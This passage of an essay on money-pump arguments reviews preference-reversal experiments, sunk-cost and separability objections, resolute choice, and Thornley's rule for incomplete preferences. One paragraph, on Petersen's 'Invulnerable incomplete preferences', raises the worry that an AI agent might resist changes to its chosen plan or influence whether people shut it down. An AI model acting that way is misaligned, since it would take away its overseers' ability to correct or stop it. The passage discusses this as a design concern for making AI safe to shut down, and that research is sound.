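Practice could explain this fall too, but Braga's figures also let us compare people who had lost money with people who had not. On the third pair, only one of the 40 people who had already been through the pump reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had never lost anything. If losing money had taught nothing, we would expect the 43 to reverse less often, since they had already answered consistently twice.

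People also reversed less on questions where nobody could lose money. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found this in *Rationality spillovers*, where they put people through this kind of market discipline and also gave them hypothetical choices, some about the environment. One of the prizes was a chance of seeing a grizzly bear, according to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*.

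### What the losses changed

Cherry and colleagues found that people became consistent mainly by lowering their prices for long shots, and did not switch to choosing the long shot. This fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier explanation that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough for the odds.

In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested where the inconsistency lies by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Braga reports on 620 reversals in which the sum lay between the person's two prices. In about two-thirds of these, the person chose the money over both bets, despite having priced the long shot above that sum. Only 10% showed cyclic choices, in which the person chose the safe bet over the long shot, the long shot over the money, and the money over the safe bet.

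So most people in the arbitrage experiments probably did not have preferences like Mr. S.'s. They had set too high a price on one bet and could lower it without giving up any choice they cared about, whereas Mr. S. would have to change which contract he prefers. Cyclic choices do occur when no pricing is involved. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had earlier collected 1,856 sets of three choices, of which 14% formed a loop of this kind and 3% formed the opposite loop. But learning to ask less for a long shot does not show that someone would give up cyclic preferences.

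Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, question whether the reversals reflect unusual preferences. They re-examined existing data and found that when people had a financial reason to answer truthfully, a model of stable preferences plus errors fitted as well as any model could. On that view, the losses helped people state their preferences more accurately without changing them.

These experiments cannot show whether people would have walked away, because both Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien and Chu and Chu required them to make trades that matched their answers. People could not follow Schick's advice to see what is going on and refuse further deals. They could stop losing only by changing their answers. In Chu and Chu's version nobody played the bets, so the answers only determined the trades. A person could escape the pump by giving the bet they chose the higher price, whatever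 they thought of the bets.

Some people seem to have learned more than how to avoid the pump. Loomes and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Cherry and Shogren found that the pump also tended to lower people's prices for lotteries with unlikely prizes, even when they priced a lottery by itself and had no related choice to be consistent with. This is an improvement if they had been asking too much, but someone who lowers their price for every such lottery may sell a good one too cheaply.

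Cherry and Shogren also produced these effects without taking any money, by explaining money pumps with made-up examples. So people may not need to lose anything to change if someone else points out the inconsistency, whereas an agent that monitors its own losses has to find it without that help.

### Experience without an exploiter

People might learn the same lesson from ordinary trading. Cox and Grether (1996) had groups of five people offer the same bet for sale five times in a row. Each time, the person who asked the lowest price sold the bet at the second-lowest price, and the other four played it. According to Braga, 75% of those who chose the safe bet had asked more for the long shot in the first auction, but 28% had done so in the fifth. Among those who chose the long shot, the share who had asked more for the safe bet rose from 8% to 33%, though the numbers were small. The remaining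 reversals looked more like random mistakes.

Loomes and colleagues suspect that some of this improvement isn't real. People in repeated auctions tend to move their prices towards the last market price, even when it has no bearing on what the bet is worth to them. In an auction like Cox and Grether's, the market price is lower than most people's asking price, so asking prices fall. They fall further for long shots because people disagree more about what those bets are worth. This makes reversals rarer even if nobody has noticed an inconsistency.

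Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets that controlled for this drift, and preference reversal did not fade. The gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to sell it, another well-known anomaly, did fade. So trading experience does not reliably remove the inconsistency that a money pump exploits. It seems to help if people see a loss that follows directly from their own answers, or if someone explains how those answers could lead to one.

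The arbitrage experiments made that kind of feedback easy to see. People lost cash to one experimenter within minutes, and they could see the loss without waiting for a lottery to be drawn. A hidden fee or a weak pump would be much harder to spot. Loomes and colleagues think that people outside the laboratory rarely meet a visible pump except in confidence tricks, and that they protect themselves from those with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email. Such a rule works before any money is lost, even if a person's preferences are inconsistent.

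### Why money pumps are hard to find

*Real-world examples of money-pumping?* describes a search that found no clear case, which is odd if a third of people can fall for a pump. The post and its comments offer several explanations.

One is that people learn. A commenter suggested that an exploiter can use a given loop only a few times before the victim notices and repairs it, which is consistent with Chu and Chu's average of 1.7 rounds. Another pointed to penny auctions, which charge customers for every bid. The available data suggest that people gradually catch on and leave. These sites do not exploit a loop of preferences, but their customers were free to stop dealing, unlike the laboratory subjects.

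Another explanation is that pumping people isn't profitable. The exploiter has to find someone with a suitable inconsistency, work out what it is, and arrange the trades. Suppose that 35% of the people he approaches are vulnerable, as in Chu and Chu's first pair, and that each loses $3.27 a round, the average gap in Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's pumped group, for 1.7 rounds. He would make roughly $2 per person approached, before paying for his time. Larger stakes would bring in more, but people would presumably also think harder about them. The effort of finding victims deters exploiters partly because victims learn quickly. If they never learned, an exploiter could spend a long time looking for one and still profit, and more people would try it.

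It is also possible that pumps are common and nobody recognises them. The post observes that a pump must feel like "a series of gratifying transactions" to the victim, so someone who searches his memory for swindles will miss it. The victim might also lose time, affection or status instead of money.

This explanation is too broad, because almost any purchase can then look like a pump. Commenters argued about gamblers, who keep paying casinos although they would rather have the money. Some saw a pump, while others thought that gamblers are buying excitement, much as people buy cinema tickets. A better candidate is one commenter's acquaintance, who would buy a new games console, find that he couldn't pay his rent, sell the console cheaply to friends, and do much the same again a few months later. He could see the losses but did not learn from them. However, other commenters blamed bad budgeting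 or short-sightedness, and he did get to use each console before selling it.

Purchase records can reveal inconsistencies that the buyers never noticed. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum calculate how much money someone could extract from a consumer whose purchases conflict. Suppose a household buys a basket of fish for $50 in a week when a basket of beef costs $45. The next week the prices are swapped, and it buys the beef for $50. The first purchase suggests that the household prefers the fish, but the second suggests that it prefers the beef. If this pattern continued, someone could buy each basket for $45, sell it to the household a week later for $50, and make $5 each time.

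Echenique and colleagues found many such conflicts in records of household food spending, but most would have yielded little money. Allowing for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational, and a household's tastes may have changed from week to week. Their result supports the view that many people are open to pumps too small to be worth anyone's trouble, at least when buying groceries. It cannot rule out pumps in which the victim loses time or affection, which spending records don't show.

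## Is it rational to let past losses guide the next choice?

Suppose Mr. S. has traded once around the ring of contracts and lost $60. The dean again offers him contract C for $20, and Mr. S. refuses because of what he has lost. But he still prefers C at that price to A, and refusing will not bring back the $60. He seems to be counting a sunk cost, which is a cost he cannot recover. People usually make this mistake by carrying on, as when someone sits through a dull film because the ticket cost $15. Mr. S. stops instead, but he too is letting money already spent affect his choice.

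### The sunk-cost objection

The objection relies on decision-tree separability. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent may face and where each leads. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines separability as the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach.

Gustafsson's argument is easiest to follow in the last of the dean's three exchanges. Mr. S. holds B and has paid $40. He knows that the dean will offer him A for $20 and then leave for good.

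1. Mr. S. can now have either B or A for another $20. To keep A for free, he would have had to refuse the first offer.
2. Leaving aside how he got here, he prefers A for $20 to B.
3. The only thing that counts against accepting is that he would complete the pump, by paying for a contract he could have kept.
4. Refusing would not give him another chance to keep A for free. He has lost that chance whatever he does.
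5. A loss that is the same either way gives him no reason to prefer one option to the other. So it would be irrational to refuse only to avoid completing the pump.

Gustafsson still thinks it irrational to pay for something one could keep for free. But he sees nothing irrational in paying for it once it is no longer free, which is Mr. S.'s position at the last exchange. He blames the cyclic preferences that led Mr. S. there.

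Gustafsson thinks this objection also applies to the Upfront Money Pump, even though Mr. S. has lost nothing when he receives the first offer. He argues that Mr. S. already knows he will not end up with A for free, so Mr. S. should treat that chance as lost too.

The fifth step is the easiest to dispute. Someone who hates being made a fool of could say that avoiding it is one of the things he cares about. Gustafsson admits that a purely formal decision theory would allow any preference, and that ruling this one out is a substantial further claim.

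Mr. S. could also have a forward-looking reason to refuse. Suppose A is worth $25 more to him than B, but completing the round would put him in a bad mood that he would pay $10 to avoid. Buying A for $20 would then leave him $5 worse off than refusing. Separability lets him count the bad mood because it is still to come. Elliott Thornley, who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, makes a similar point about lotteries in a comment on the recent LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom*. He thinks that winning nothing and feeling disappointed is a different outcome from just winning nothing. Gustafsson's argument applies only to someone who wants to avoid the pump for its own sake.

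### Losses as evidence

Mr. S. can also use his losses to predict what will happen next. He then has a reason to refuse that doesn't treat the lost money as a cost of the new trade.

Suppose he didn't know what the dean was planning when they began. After one round, he knows that the dean made another offer each time he accepted one, and that he accepted them all. If he expects the same to happen again, he expects that taking C will lead to B and back to A, at a cost of another $60. If he refuses, he keeps A and pays nothing more. He prefers that, so he refuses. The $60 he has already paid changed his forecast, but it isn't part of the comparison. He compares only future results, so he respects separability.

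He doesn't have to be very sure of the forecast. Suppose C is worth $25 more to him than A, so that buying C for $20 and stopping there would be a gain of $5. Going all the way round would be a loss of $60. If he weighs the two by their chances, and p is the chance that he goes all the way round, accepting is worth

5 × (1 − p) − 60 × p = 5 − 65p dollars.

This is positive only if p is below 1 in 13. After one full round, he would need a good deal of confidence in himself to accept.

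If he does have that confidence, he can take C and refuse B when the dean offers it. He has learned from the record to do what he would have done from the start if he had known the offers and used backward induction.

In the case where Mr. S. knew all three offers in advance and has reached the last, he can learn nothing from his record about the dean, who is about to leave, or about his own later choices, because there are none. If a loss monitor made him refuse the last offer, he would keep B and be $40 poorer. He would rather have A and be $60 poorer, so Gustafsson's objection succeeds in this case.

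Past losses can be a reason to refuse even a final trade when the agent doesn't know exactly what he is buying. If Mr. S. has a long run of losses betting on the dean's visitors, this suggests that the dean knows something he doesn't, and that the next bet is probably worse than it looks.

Mr. S. can check whether he is treating his losses as evidence or as a cost by imagining that a colleague had lost the $60 to the same dean. He could learn nearly as much about the dean from the colleague's loss as from his own, though less about himself. If the colleague's loss wouldn't worry him at all, he is probably treating his own $60 as a cost. He can also ask whether he would still refuse to trade if he learned that the dean was leaving after this trade. If C would then be a good buy but he would refuse it anyway, he has some reason for refusing other than his forecast.

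### Do money-pump arguments assume an agent without memory?

A money pump can work on an agent who remembers what has just happened to him, because separability doesn't require forgetting. Mr. S. needs memory to know where he is in the tree, since he holds contract A both before the dean's first offer and after accepting the third. He can also use what he remembers to predict what will happen, but he can't treat an option as better or worse merely because of what he did or lost earlier.

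Gustafsson himself lets agents learn from their past, since he accepts that someone who has made one mistake may expect to make others.

But the agent in these pumps knows every offer in advance, so it learns nothing new from its memory. A record of its losses could protect it only if the agent treated the past as a reason in itself, and several philosophers and economists think that doing so can sometimes be rational.

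### Keeping to a plan

Suppose Mr. S. has decided never to spend more than $40 on exchanging contracts. This limit would make him refuse the dean's last offer, even though he knows that no others will follow. He can defend the refusal by saying that he is keeping to his plan, but not by predicting further offers.

Edward McClennen developed this approach, called resolute choice, in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a resolute agent as one who looks over the whole tree at the start, picks the best plan, and carries it out without reconsidering at each step. In the Upfront Money Pump, Mr. S. would plan to refuse everything and keep A for free.

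Gustafsson's main objection is that a resolute agent acts against its own preference. Mr. S. does this at the third upfront offer, when he follows his plan and refuses a free swap of A for C even though he prefers C. A defender could answer that the plan has benefited him, because without it he would have paid $20 at the start. Gustafsson grants that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan. But by the third offer Mr. S. has already avoided that payment, and the plan now only stops him from getting C.

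Perhaps adopting the plan changes Mr. S.'s preferences so that he no longer wants C, or makes him unable to accept it. Gustafsson doubts that merely deciding to do something makes a person unable to do otherwise. He also objects that both versions give Mr. S. an option the original problem did not include, much like Odysseus's option of having his crew tie him to the mast. That option may also cost money. If changing his preferences or binding himself cost $30, Mr. S. would pay the dean instead, because that would let him keep A for $20.

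In another version, Mr. S. cares about keeping to his plans. At the third offer, he would therefore rather keep A and stick to the plan than take C and break it. Gustafsson asks why he should care at that point about a decision he made before the first offer, when his reasons for it are gone. This objection is similar to the sunk-cost argument, but it is about a past decision rather than a past loss.

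These objections are strongest against someone who keeps to a plan for its own sake. Mr. S. may have other reasons to respect his $40 limit. If he breaks it today, he may find it harder to keep tomorrow, and that is a future harm. But this reason, too, no longer applies if he knows he will never need the limit again.

### Risks already borne

History may matter in a different way to someone whose preferences violate independence. The woman with the lottery ticket, for example, pays $1 to replace her possible $1 million prize with a coin toss for $3 million, then pays another $1 to switch back when her ticket wins.

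The second payment depends on her judging the coin toss as though she had never faced the draw. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects this, arguing that a risk someone has borne still matters after it is over, even if the bad result did not happen. The woman has just come through a one-in-three risk of winning nothing. Someone who faced the same choice between $1 million and the coin toss without having taken any risk could reasonably choose differently. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* sums up Machina's view by describing today's preference as an update of yesterday's.

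If the woman updates her preferences like this, she still wants the coin toss after her ticket wins and doesn't pay to undo the contract. She has spent $1 on something she wanted, a chance of $3 million. Unlike a resolute agent who acts against a preference, she does what she now prefers.

Wei Dai made a related point in a comment on *Money pumping*. Armstrong's proof that violating independence exposes an agent to weak pumps assumes that the agent ranks the prizes the same way before and after the draw. Wei Dai objected that an agent that violates independence can avoid the pump if its ranking changes after the draw, and that to stay consistent "your preferences have to change as events occur". He described what the agent must do to avoid the pump, whereas Machina offers a reason why the change might make sense.

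*On The Independence Axiom* describes a similar case, in which a parent has a car to give to one of two children. The parent would be equally happy for either child to have it but would rather toss a coin than choose. After the coin lands, the parent can again either choose or toss. If only the remaining options mattered, the parent would want to toss again, and could go on tossing forever. Most parents would give the car to the winner, because the other child has had a fair chance.

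One can also explain this without giving up separability. Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* allows fairness, regret and even sunk costs to affect a decision, as long as the consequences are described to include them. Giving a child the car after a fair toss is then a different outcome from simply giving it to that child. Mr. S. might likewise say that having A after losing money to a pump is different from just having A. But if he could draw such distinctions without limit, he could make any choice look rational. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. Fairness may pass this test, but Gustafsson denies that having gone through a pump does.

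Machina's argument therefore gives little support to a loss monitor. It lets the woman take account of a risk she has run, but the dean's exchanges involve no risk. And she should keep the coin toss because of the draw she has been through, whether or not she has lost money.

### Must a choice depend only on what is still possible?

Hammond showed in 1988 that independence follows from dynamic consistency and consequentialism together. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plans one makes. Consequentialism, Hammond's term for a principle close to separability, requires a choice to depend only on what is still possible. *On The Independence Axiom* accepts the proof but keeps only dynamic consistency. Someone who always carries out her plan will not pay to undo it halfway, so she cannot lose money to this kind of pump even if her preferences violate independence.

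The post originally said that agents who use backward induction are also safe. Thornley pointed out that they can still pay for something they could have kept for free, and the post now includes a correction. He also raised Gustafsson's dilemma, that a resolute agent either acts against its preferences or changes them.

The post's author answered with the example of an agent that wants its wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run. This agent cares about the whole path of its wealth, and this preference stays the same at every step. So when it sticks to its strategy, it neither violates nor changes its preference.

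Other commenters doubted that the example helps. One noted that agents who satisfy independence also stick to their plans, so the author needed a case where the agent would choose differently if it looked only at what was still possible. Another argued that this agent maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, which is an ordinary utility function, and so satisfies independence. The author replied that this is true only when gains compound. When gains add up, the theory behind the example ranks gambles by average money, and a preference can then depend on what other gambles the agent faces. Even if that is right, it shows that the agent violates independence but doesn't provide the case the first commenter asked for.

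The same commenter complained that an agent who gives up consequentialism ends up with less than it could have had, because it will sometimes take an option it likes less than another available one. The usual complaint about money pumps is the same, so he thought it strange to worry about one and accept the other. This is a fair objection to someone who keeps to a plan while wanting to break it. It has less force against the woman as Machina describes her, because she prefers the coin toss when she chooses it.

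Johanna Thoma, in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), argues that the case against such preferences fails whether the woman's attitude to risk is part of what she ultimately wants or she cares about risk only as a means to good outcomes. In the first case, the fact that her choices cost her money isn't enough to show that they defeat her own ends. In the second, Thoma thinks she can avoid the harmful choices without giving up her preferences. The argument concerns attitudes to uncertain prospects, so it doesn't directly help Mr. S., whose conflicting preferences are among three contracts with certain outcomes.

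### Remembering what one turned down

*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a rule for agents with incomplete preferences that uses the past without requiring them to act against their preferences. Suppose a woman owns a Fabergé egg, and a dealer has found her lost wedding album. She doesn't prefer either to the other, but she doesn't think them equally good, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't make her prefer it. The dealer offers to swap the album for the egg. If she agrees, he will offer to swap back for $1. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she will have paid $1 for her own egg.

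Thornley's rule is never to choose an option that one likes less than something one has already turned down. When the woman takes the album, she turns down having the egg for free. She likes paying $1 for the egg less than having it for free, so the rule requires her to keep the album. She doesn't prefer the egg at that price to the album, so by her own preferences she loses nothing by keeping it.

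Thornley proves that the rule never forces such an agent to act against a preference, if its strict preferences are transitive and it looks ahead with full knowledge of the offers. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It likes Y less than X, so the rule forbids Y. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it liked Z even less than Y. But then, by transitivity, it would like both Y and Z less than X, and looking ahead would have kept it from turning down X.

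The proof fails if the agent doesn't know what is coming. Suppose someone turns down a job at $60,000 because she expects a better offer. None comes, and the firm now offers her the same job at $50,000. Under the rule, she must stay unemployed, even if she would much rather take the job. So the rule is safest for agents that know what is coming, but a loss monitor is less useful to them than to agents that don't.

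Gustafsson objects that the woman has no reason to follow the rule when the time comes to use it. By then she holds the album and can no longer have the egg for free. She doesn't prefer keeping the album to paying $1 for the egg, so he sees nothing irrational in swapping. She might argue that her first swap was rational only if she now keeps the album, but Gustafsson doesn't see why whether an earlier choice was rational should matter to her now. If she ends up paying for the egg, she should regret her first choice, which was to give it up. He concludes that she should be cautious at the start and refuse to give up the egg.

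Gustafsson then designs a pump that exploits this caution. The dealer announces four offers and will stop as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she is cautious in Gustafsson's way | If she follows Thornley's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 and keep the egg | Accepts | Refuses |
| 2. Pay $2 and keep the egg | Might accept | Refuses, because she turned down paying $1 |
| 3. Swap the egg for the album, free | Would accept | May accept or refuse |
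| 4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | Might accept | Refuses, because she turned down the free swap |

The cautious woman reasons backward from the bottom of the table. At the fourth offer she might pay $1 for the album, so at the third she would take it for free. At the second, she might choose either the album or the egg for $2. Refusing the first offer might then leave her paying $2 for the egg, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the egg for $1, so she pays the $1. With Thornley's rule, she ends up with either the egg or the album and pays nothing.

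Gustafsson thinks that she should be cautious even if she is certain she would follow the rule. He argues that whether her first choice is rational cannot depend on what she will actually do later, and that she would not be irrational to break the rule. This seems too strict. If she has good reason to expect that she will refuse to pay $2, she has nothing to guard against by paying $1. Thornley also doesn't need to show that breaking the rule is irrational, because he is asking whether capable artificial agents would end up with complete preferences. For that, it is enough that they could follow the rule without making themselves worse off.

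The rule has to depend on what the agent held earlier, not just on what it holds now. Thornley makes this point in a comment on *Why not subagents*, which treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of members with different rankings, any of whom can veto a trade. Suppose the agent has the egg, and the dealer offers to trade it for the album and then trade the egg back with an extra $1. A member who ranks the egg above the album vetoes the first trade, so the agent never gets the extra dollar, although every member wants it.

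Petersen defends a similar rule for whole plans in *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* (2023). A commenter interested in designing AI systems that do not try to influence whether people shut them down objected that once such an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. He worried that it might then resist any change to the plan. Petersen agreed that the rule alone would not make an AI system safe to shut down, but he denied that the agent's preferences become complete. If the agent could have picked either of two plans, picking one doesn't show that it prefers that one, and it might pick the other next time.

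This kind of memory differs from what a loss monitor records. When the dealer offers to sell back the egg, the woman has lost no money, so the monitor would have recorded nothing. She refuses because she remembers that she could have kept the egg for free.

Thornley's rule would also protect Mr. S. from the dean's three upfront offers. He refuses to pay $20 for A. The rule then forbids B, which he likes less than paying $20 for A, and then C, which he likes less than B. He keeps A and pays nothing. But his preferences are cyclic, so Thornley's proof does not cover him, and at the last offer he has to turn down a free swap to a contract he prefers.

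## Does a working monitor excuse preferences that violate expected utility theory?

Suppose Mr. S.'s loss monitor works as well as anyone could hope, so that he loses $60 to one dean and then refuses every later cycle of trades. The monitor has stopped the money pump, but in the money-pump argument the pump is only evidence that something is wrong with his preferences, and they are still cyclic.

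### The danger and the fault

The philosopher David Lewis drew this distinction for beliefs when discussing Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair to someone but together guarantee a loss. He pointed out that few people offer such bets, and that anyone who recognizes one in advance can refuse to deal with the person offering it. But he thought that someone open to a Dutch book has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction", which is irrational whether or not it is risky. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes Lewis's passage and applies it to money pumps.

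Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance that it will stay dry. He will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and up to 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets always pay exactly $1. He would not pay $1.20 for a certain dollar, but he can end up doing so by buying the tickets separately. Once he notices, he can stop buying both tickets and save 20 cents each time, but he will still have two beliefs that cannot both be right.

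Mr. S. also responds differently to the same transaction depending on how the dean presents it. He would refuse to pay $60 just to keep contract A if the dean proposed the whole round as a single deal, but he accepts each of the three exchanges that make up the round. A loss monitor stops him from paying for a second round, but it doesn't determine which response is right.

The comparison with beliefs is not exact, though. The man's two opinions contradict each other because both are about tomorrow's weather. Mr. S.'s three comparisons between contracts conflict only if each one reflects how much the two contracts are worth to him separately. Someone can deny that he has contradicted himself if they think C can be better than A in a direct choice between them without either having a worth of its own.

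### One choice among three contracts

In 2013, Gustafsson tried to show the fault without any trading. Suppose the dean lays the three contracts on his desk and tells Mr. S. to take one for free. Mr. S. has no series of offers to plan for and no payments to record. But whichever contract he takes, he will prefer another, as Davidson and his co-authors had already noted. Gustafsson concluded that exploitation only dramatises a fault that exists without it. If so, it doesn't matter that a victim could catch on, as Schick suggested, or keep to a plan, as McClennen suggested.

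Levy thinks this argument assumes that someone's preferences between pairs of options settle what they prefer among three. Gustafsson answered that we don't need to know which contract Mr. S. would take, since the dean can force him to take one, and whichever he takes, he will prefer another. Levy replies that forcing him to choose doesn't show what he prefers among the three. Mr. S. could pick at random, or he could judge the three contracts together instead of consulting his pairwise preferences.

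Levy borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which a man called Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. His reason is that staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, whereas choosing Rome over mountaineering looks cultured. If Maurice can choose among all three, he can happily go to Rome without a preference for staying at home spoiling the trip.

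One could answer that Maurice's preferences aren't cyclic, because staying at home out of cowardice and staying at home instead of seeing Rome are different options. Broome warned against explaining away every cycle like this, since nobody could then have cyclic preferences. Levy accepts the warning and considers someone for whom the two ways of staying at home are equivalent. He argues that even this person might be content with one of the three options when all are available. He concludes that neither the trading version nor the single choice shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

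*Money-Pump Arguments* treats such cases differently. Maurice may reasonably care about whether he is a coward, not which trip he turned down. So the test is whether his preferences would still be cyclic if staying at home involved no cowardice. If they would, he could face a real series of trades among those options.

Levy's reply is convincing for Maurice, who can explain why a third option matters. It is less convincing for Mr. S., because it's hard to see why the availability of the associate professorship should make the assistant professorship less attractive than the full one. He can pick a contract at random, but that doesn't explain his preference.

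Gustafsson's own book considers a rule that would let Mr. S. choose. It excludes an option only if some other available option beats both it and everything it beats. For example, C beats A, but A beats B and C doesn't beat B, so the rule permits A. It permits B and C for similar reasons. It excludes paying $20 for A when A is available for free, because getting A for free beats paying for it and everything that paying for it beats.

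But this rule does not protect him from the dean. Suppose the dean's first two exchanges are free and the last costs $20. The rule permits Mr. S. to aim for B, so he may accept the first two. Once he holds B, he can no longer get A for free, and the rule then permits him to pay $20 for it. Even if he can choose contentedly from the whole set, he still needs some protection when the options come one at a time.

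### Changing one's preferences to escape

After an alarm, Mr. S. might revise his preferences so that he no longer prefers C to A. Gustafsson thinks this would concede the money-pump argument, because if someone can escape exploitation only by adopting different preferences, the original ones still look irrational.

A monitor that only changes Mr. S.'s forecasts avoids this objection, since he still prefers C to A. But *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on a principle that makes his preferences hard to defend. If a combination of preferences would force a person to violate a requirement of rationality in at least one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation. Gustafsson argues that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations he happens to meet. Mr. S.'s monitor may protect him from every dean he ever meets, but it is still possible for him to face the Upfront Money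 Pump with full knowledge of the offers.

Someone who rejects this principle can say that preferences are good enough if they serve a person well in their actual life. Gustafsson does not deny that they might, since he says his argument isn't meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful.

Rabinowicz raises a different doubt, about whether exploitability has to be a proof of irrationality at all. He compares his persistent exploiter to a bookmaker facing someone who violates Reflection, the principle that a person's confidence in something now should match the confidence he expects to have later. For example, a darts player might give himself a 50% chance of winning tonight and know that after three beers he will think it is 80%. A bookmaker could buy a ticket from him now for $50, which pays $100 if he wins, and sell it back for $80 after the beers. The player would have the same ticket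 and $30 less. Yet 50% may be a perfectly sensible estimate, and he would be foolish to raise it now just to match his later overconfidence. (If he looks ahead, Rabinowicz notes, the bookmaker also has to be persistent.)

So a person can be exploitable over time without any fault in his initial thinking. But the player's thinking after the beers is still faulty. Mr. S. has the same preferences throughout the dean's offers, so he cannot blame his losses on a later lapse.

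### Safety without a single ranking

In 2001, the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden asked how much consistency an agent needs to be safe from money pumps. An agent can meet their formal definition of invulnerability by refusing every trade, so they added a requirement of maximal opportunism, which roughly means that the agent may not stay safe by passing up opportunities. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements and still satisfy none of the standard consistency conditions.

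A rule much cruder than their framework shows how an agent can be safe from money pumps while its preferences remain inconsistent. Suppose Mr. S. accepts an exchange only if he prefers the result, payments included, both to what he now holds and to what he started with. Each exchange costs $20, and the dean always offers the contract Mr. S. prefers to his current one.

| He starts with | He accepts | He then refuses | He ends with |
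|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B, because he prefers A for free | C, $20 poorer |
| B | A | C, because he prefers B for free | A, $20 poorer |
| C | B | A, because he prefers C for free | B, $20 poorer |

Nobody can pump him, because that would leave him with his original contract and less money, and he never moves to anything he likes less than his starting position. He also takes every exchange that improves on both his present and starting positions. But no single ranking of the contracts fits the table. C can't be at the top, for example, because he pays to give it up when he starts with it.

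Mr. S. is safe only if he keeps the same starting point. If he reset it every morning, he would go from A to C on Monday, from C to B on Tuesday, and from B back to A on Wednesday, and be $60 poorer. Gustafsson would also repeat the sunk-cost objection that Mr. S. has no reason to care about a starting position he can no longer return to.

Cubitt and Sugden also identified two conditions that, combined with maximal opportunism, restore much of expected utility theory. The agent's choices then fit one complete and transitive ranking and satisfy the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. This principle requires an agent choosing between two gambles to ignore any event in which both give the same result.

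Invulnerability and opportunism do not guarantee a consistent ranking without the extra conditions. Anyone who wants to derive expected utility theory from the threat of money pumps therefore needs a separate argument for those conditions, beyond the claim that an agent who rejects them will lose money or miss opportunities. Even with the conditions, the result falls short of the whole theory, which also requires continuity, for instance.

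### Do exploiters push agents towards expected utility?

*Money-Pump Arguments* is about what rationality requires. A separate question is what happens to agents that meet exploiters repeatedly. According to *Money pumping*, agents are vulnerable only to the extent that they deviate from the axioms. In the comments, Armstrong observed that people abandon the axioms and are only moderately exploited. He inferred that when others keep trying to pump an agent, its decision-making tends approximately towards expected utility theory. One commenter suggested rewording this to say that it tends towards something that is approximately expected utility theory.

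That people lose little to money pumps is weak evidence that they rank their options consistently. They may lose little because few exploiters try or, as research on preference reversals suggests, because they follow simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers.

How far exploiters could push Mr. S. is easier to see from his prices. Before he adopted any defences, his top prices for the dean's three exchanges ($20, $30 and $40) added up to $90. Now imagine someone for whom the contracts are worth fixed sums a, b and c. His prices round the same ring would be

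(c − a) + (b − c) + (a − b) = 0.

If Mr. S. maximises expected utility and values money at a constant rate, his prices add up to zero round every ring, in either direction. An exploiter can make money only where the total is above zero. So exploiters give him a reason to bring his totals down to zero, but no reason to keep them from falling below it.

The implicit charge of $30 per swap reduces the total he will pay to go round the dean's ring from $90 to zero, so he is safe. In the opposite direction, he now demands $70 to move from A to B, $60 from B to C, and $50 from C to A, a total of $180. No dean can profit from these demands, so exploitation will never give him a reason to change them. But he loses the benefit of the good trades he refuses, and his loss monitor will not reveal this, because refusing a trade never takes him below the no-trade baseline.

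Mr. S. can also be exploited only through goods that someone trades with him. A hundred different goods contain 161,700 groups of three. If he settled each pairwise preference by tossing a coin, about a quarter of those groups, or some 40,000, would form rings. Discovering every ring by losing $60 would cost him about $2.4 million, although repairing one would sometimes remove others. In practice he would never learn about most of them. A monitor can stop his losses in the trades he meets without giving him what expected utility theory requires, which is one consistent ranking of every prospect, including those nobody will ever offer him.

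### Adding up many gambles

Armstrong also expects convergence for a reason that does not depend on exploiters. He considers someone who has a utility function but also cares about the shape of a gamble, such as how widely its results vary (Armstrong 2009, *In conclusion*). He thinks this person should still stick to expected utility for most decisions because of what happens when those decisions are added together.

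Suppose a woman values a gamble at its average gain minus half its standard deviation. Someone offers her a coin toss in which she wins $12 or loses $10. The average gain is $1 and the standard deviation is $11, so the toss is worth 1 − 5.50 = −$4.50 to her and she refuses. For n independent tosses taken together, the average gain is n dollars but the standard deviation is only 11√n. The whole set is worth

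n − 5.5√n dollars,

which is positive from 31 tosses onwards. A thousand tosses are worth about $826 to her, fairly close to the $1,000 average. If she considers such gambles together, she will accept most of those that are favourable on average, much as someone would who simply maximised expected money.

Neither this argument nor the threat of money pumps applies to a decision that will never be repeated. Armstrong gives the example of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a small payment and promises an enormous reward. However unlikely the stranger is to keep his word, he can promise enough to make the expected utility of paying him high. Armstrong says that someone who expected to meet such strangers a vast number of times would have to use expected utility, but someone who doesn't expect this is free to decide otherwise. Armstrong himself would penalise gambles with extremely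 large standard deviations, as long as they are rare.

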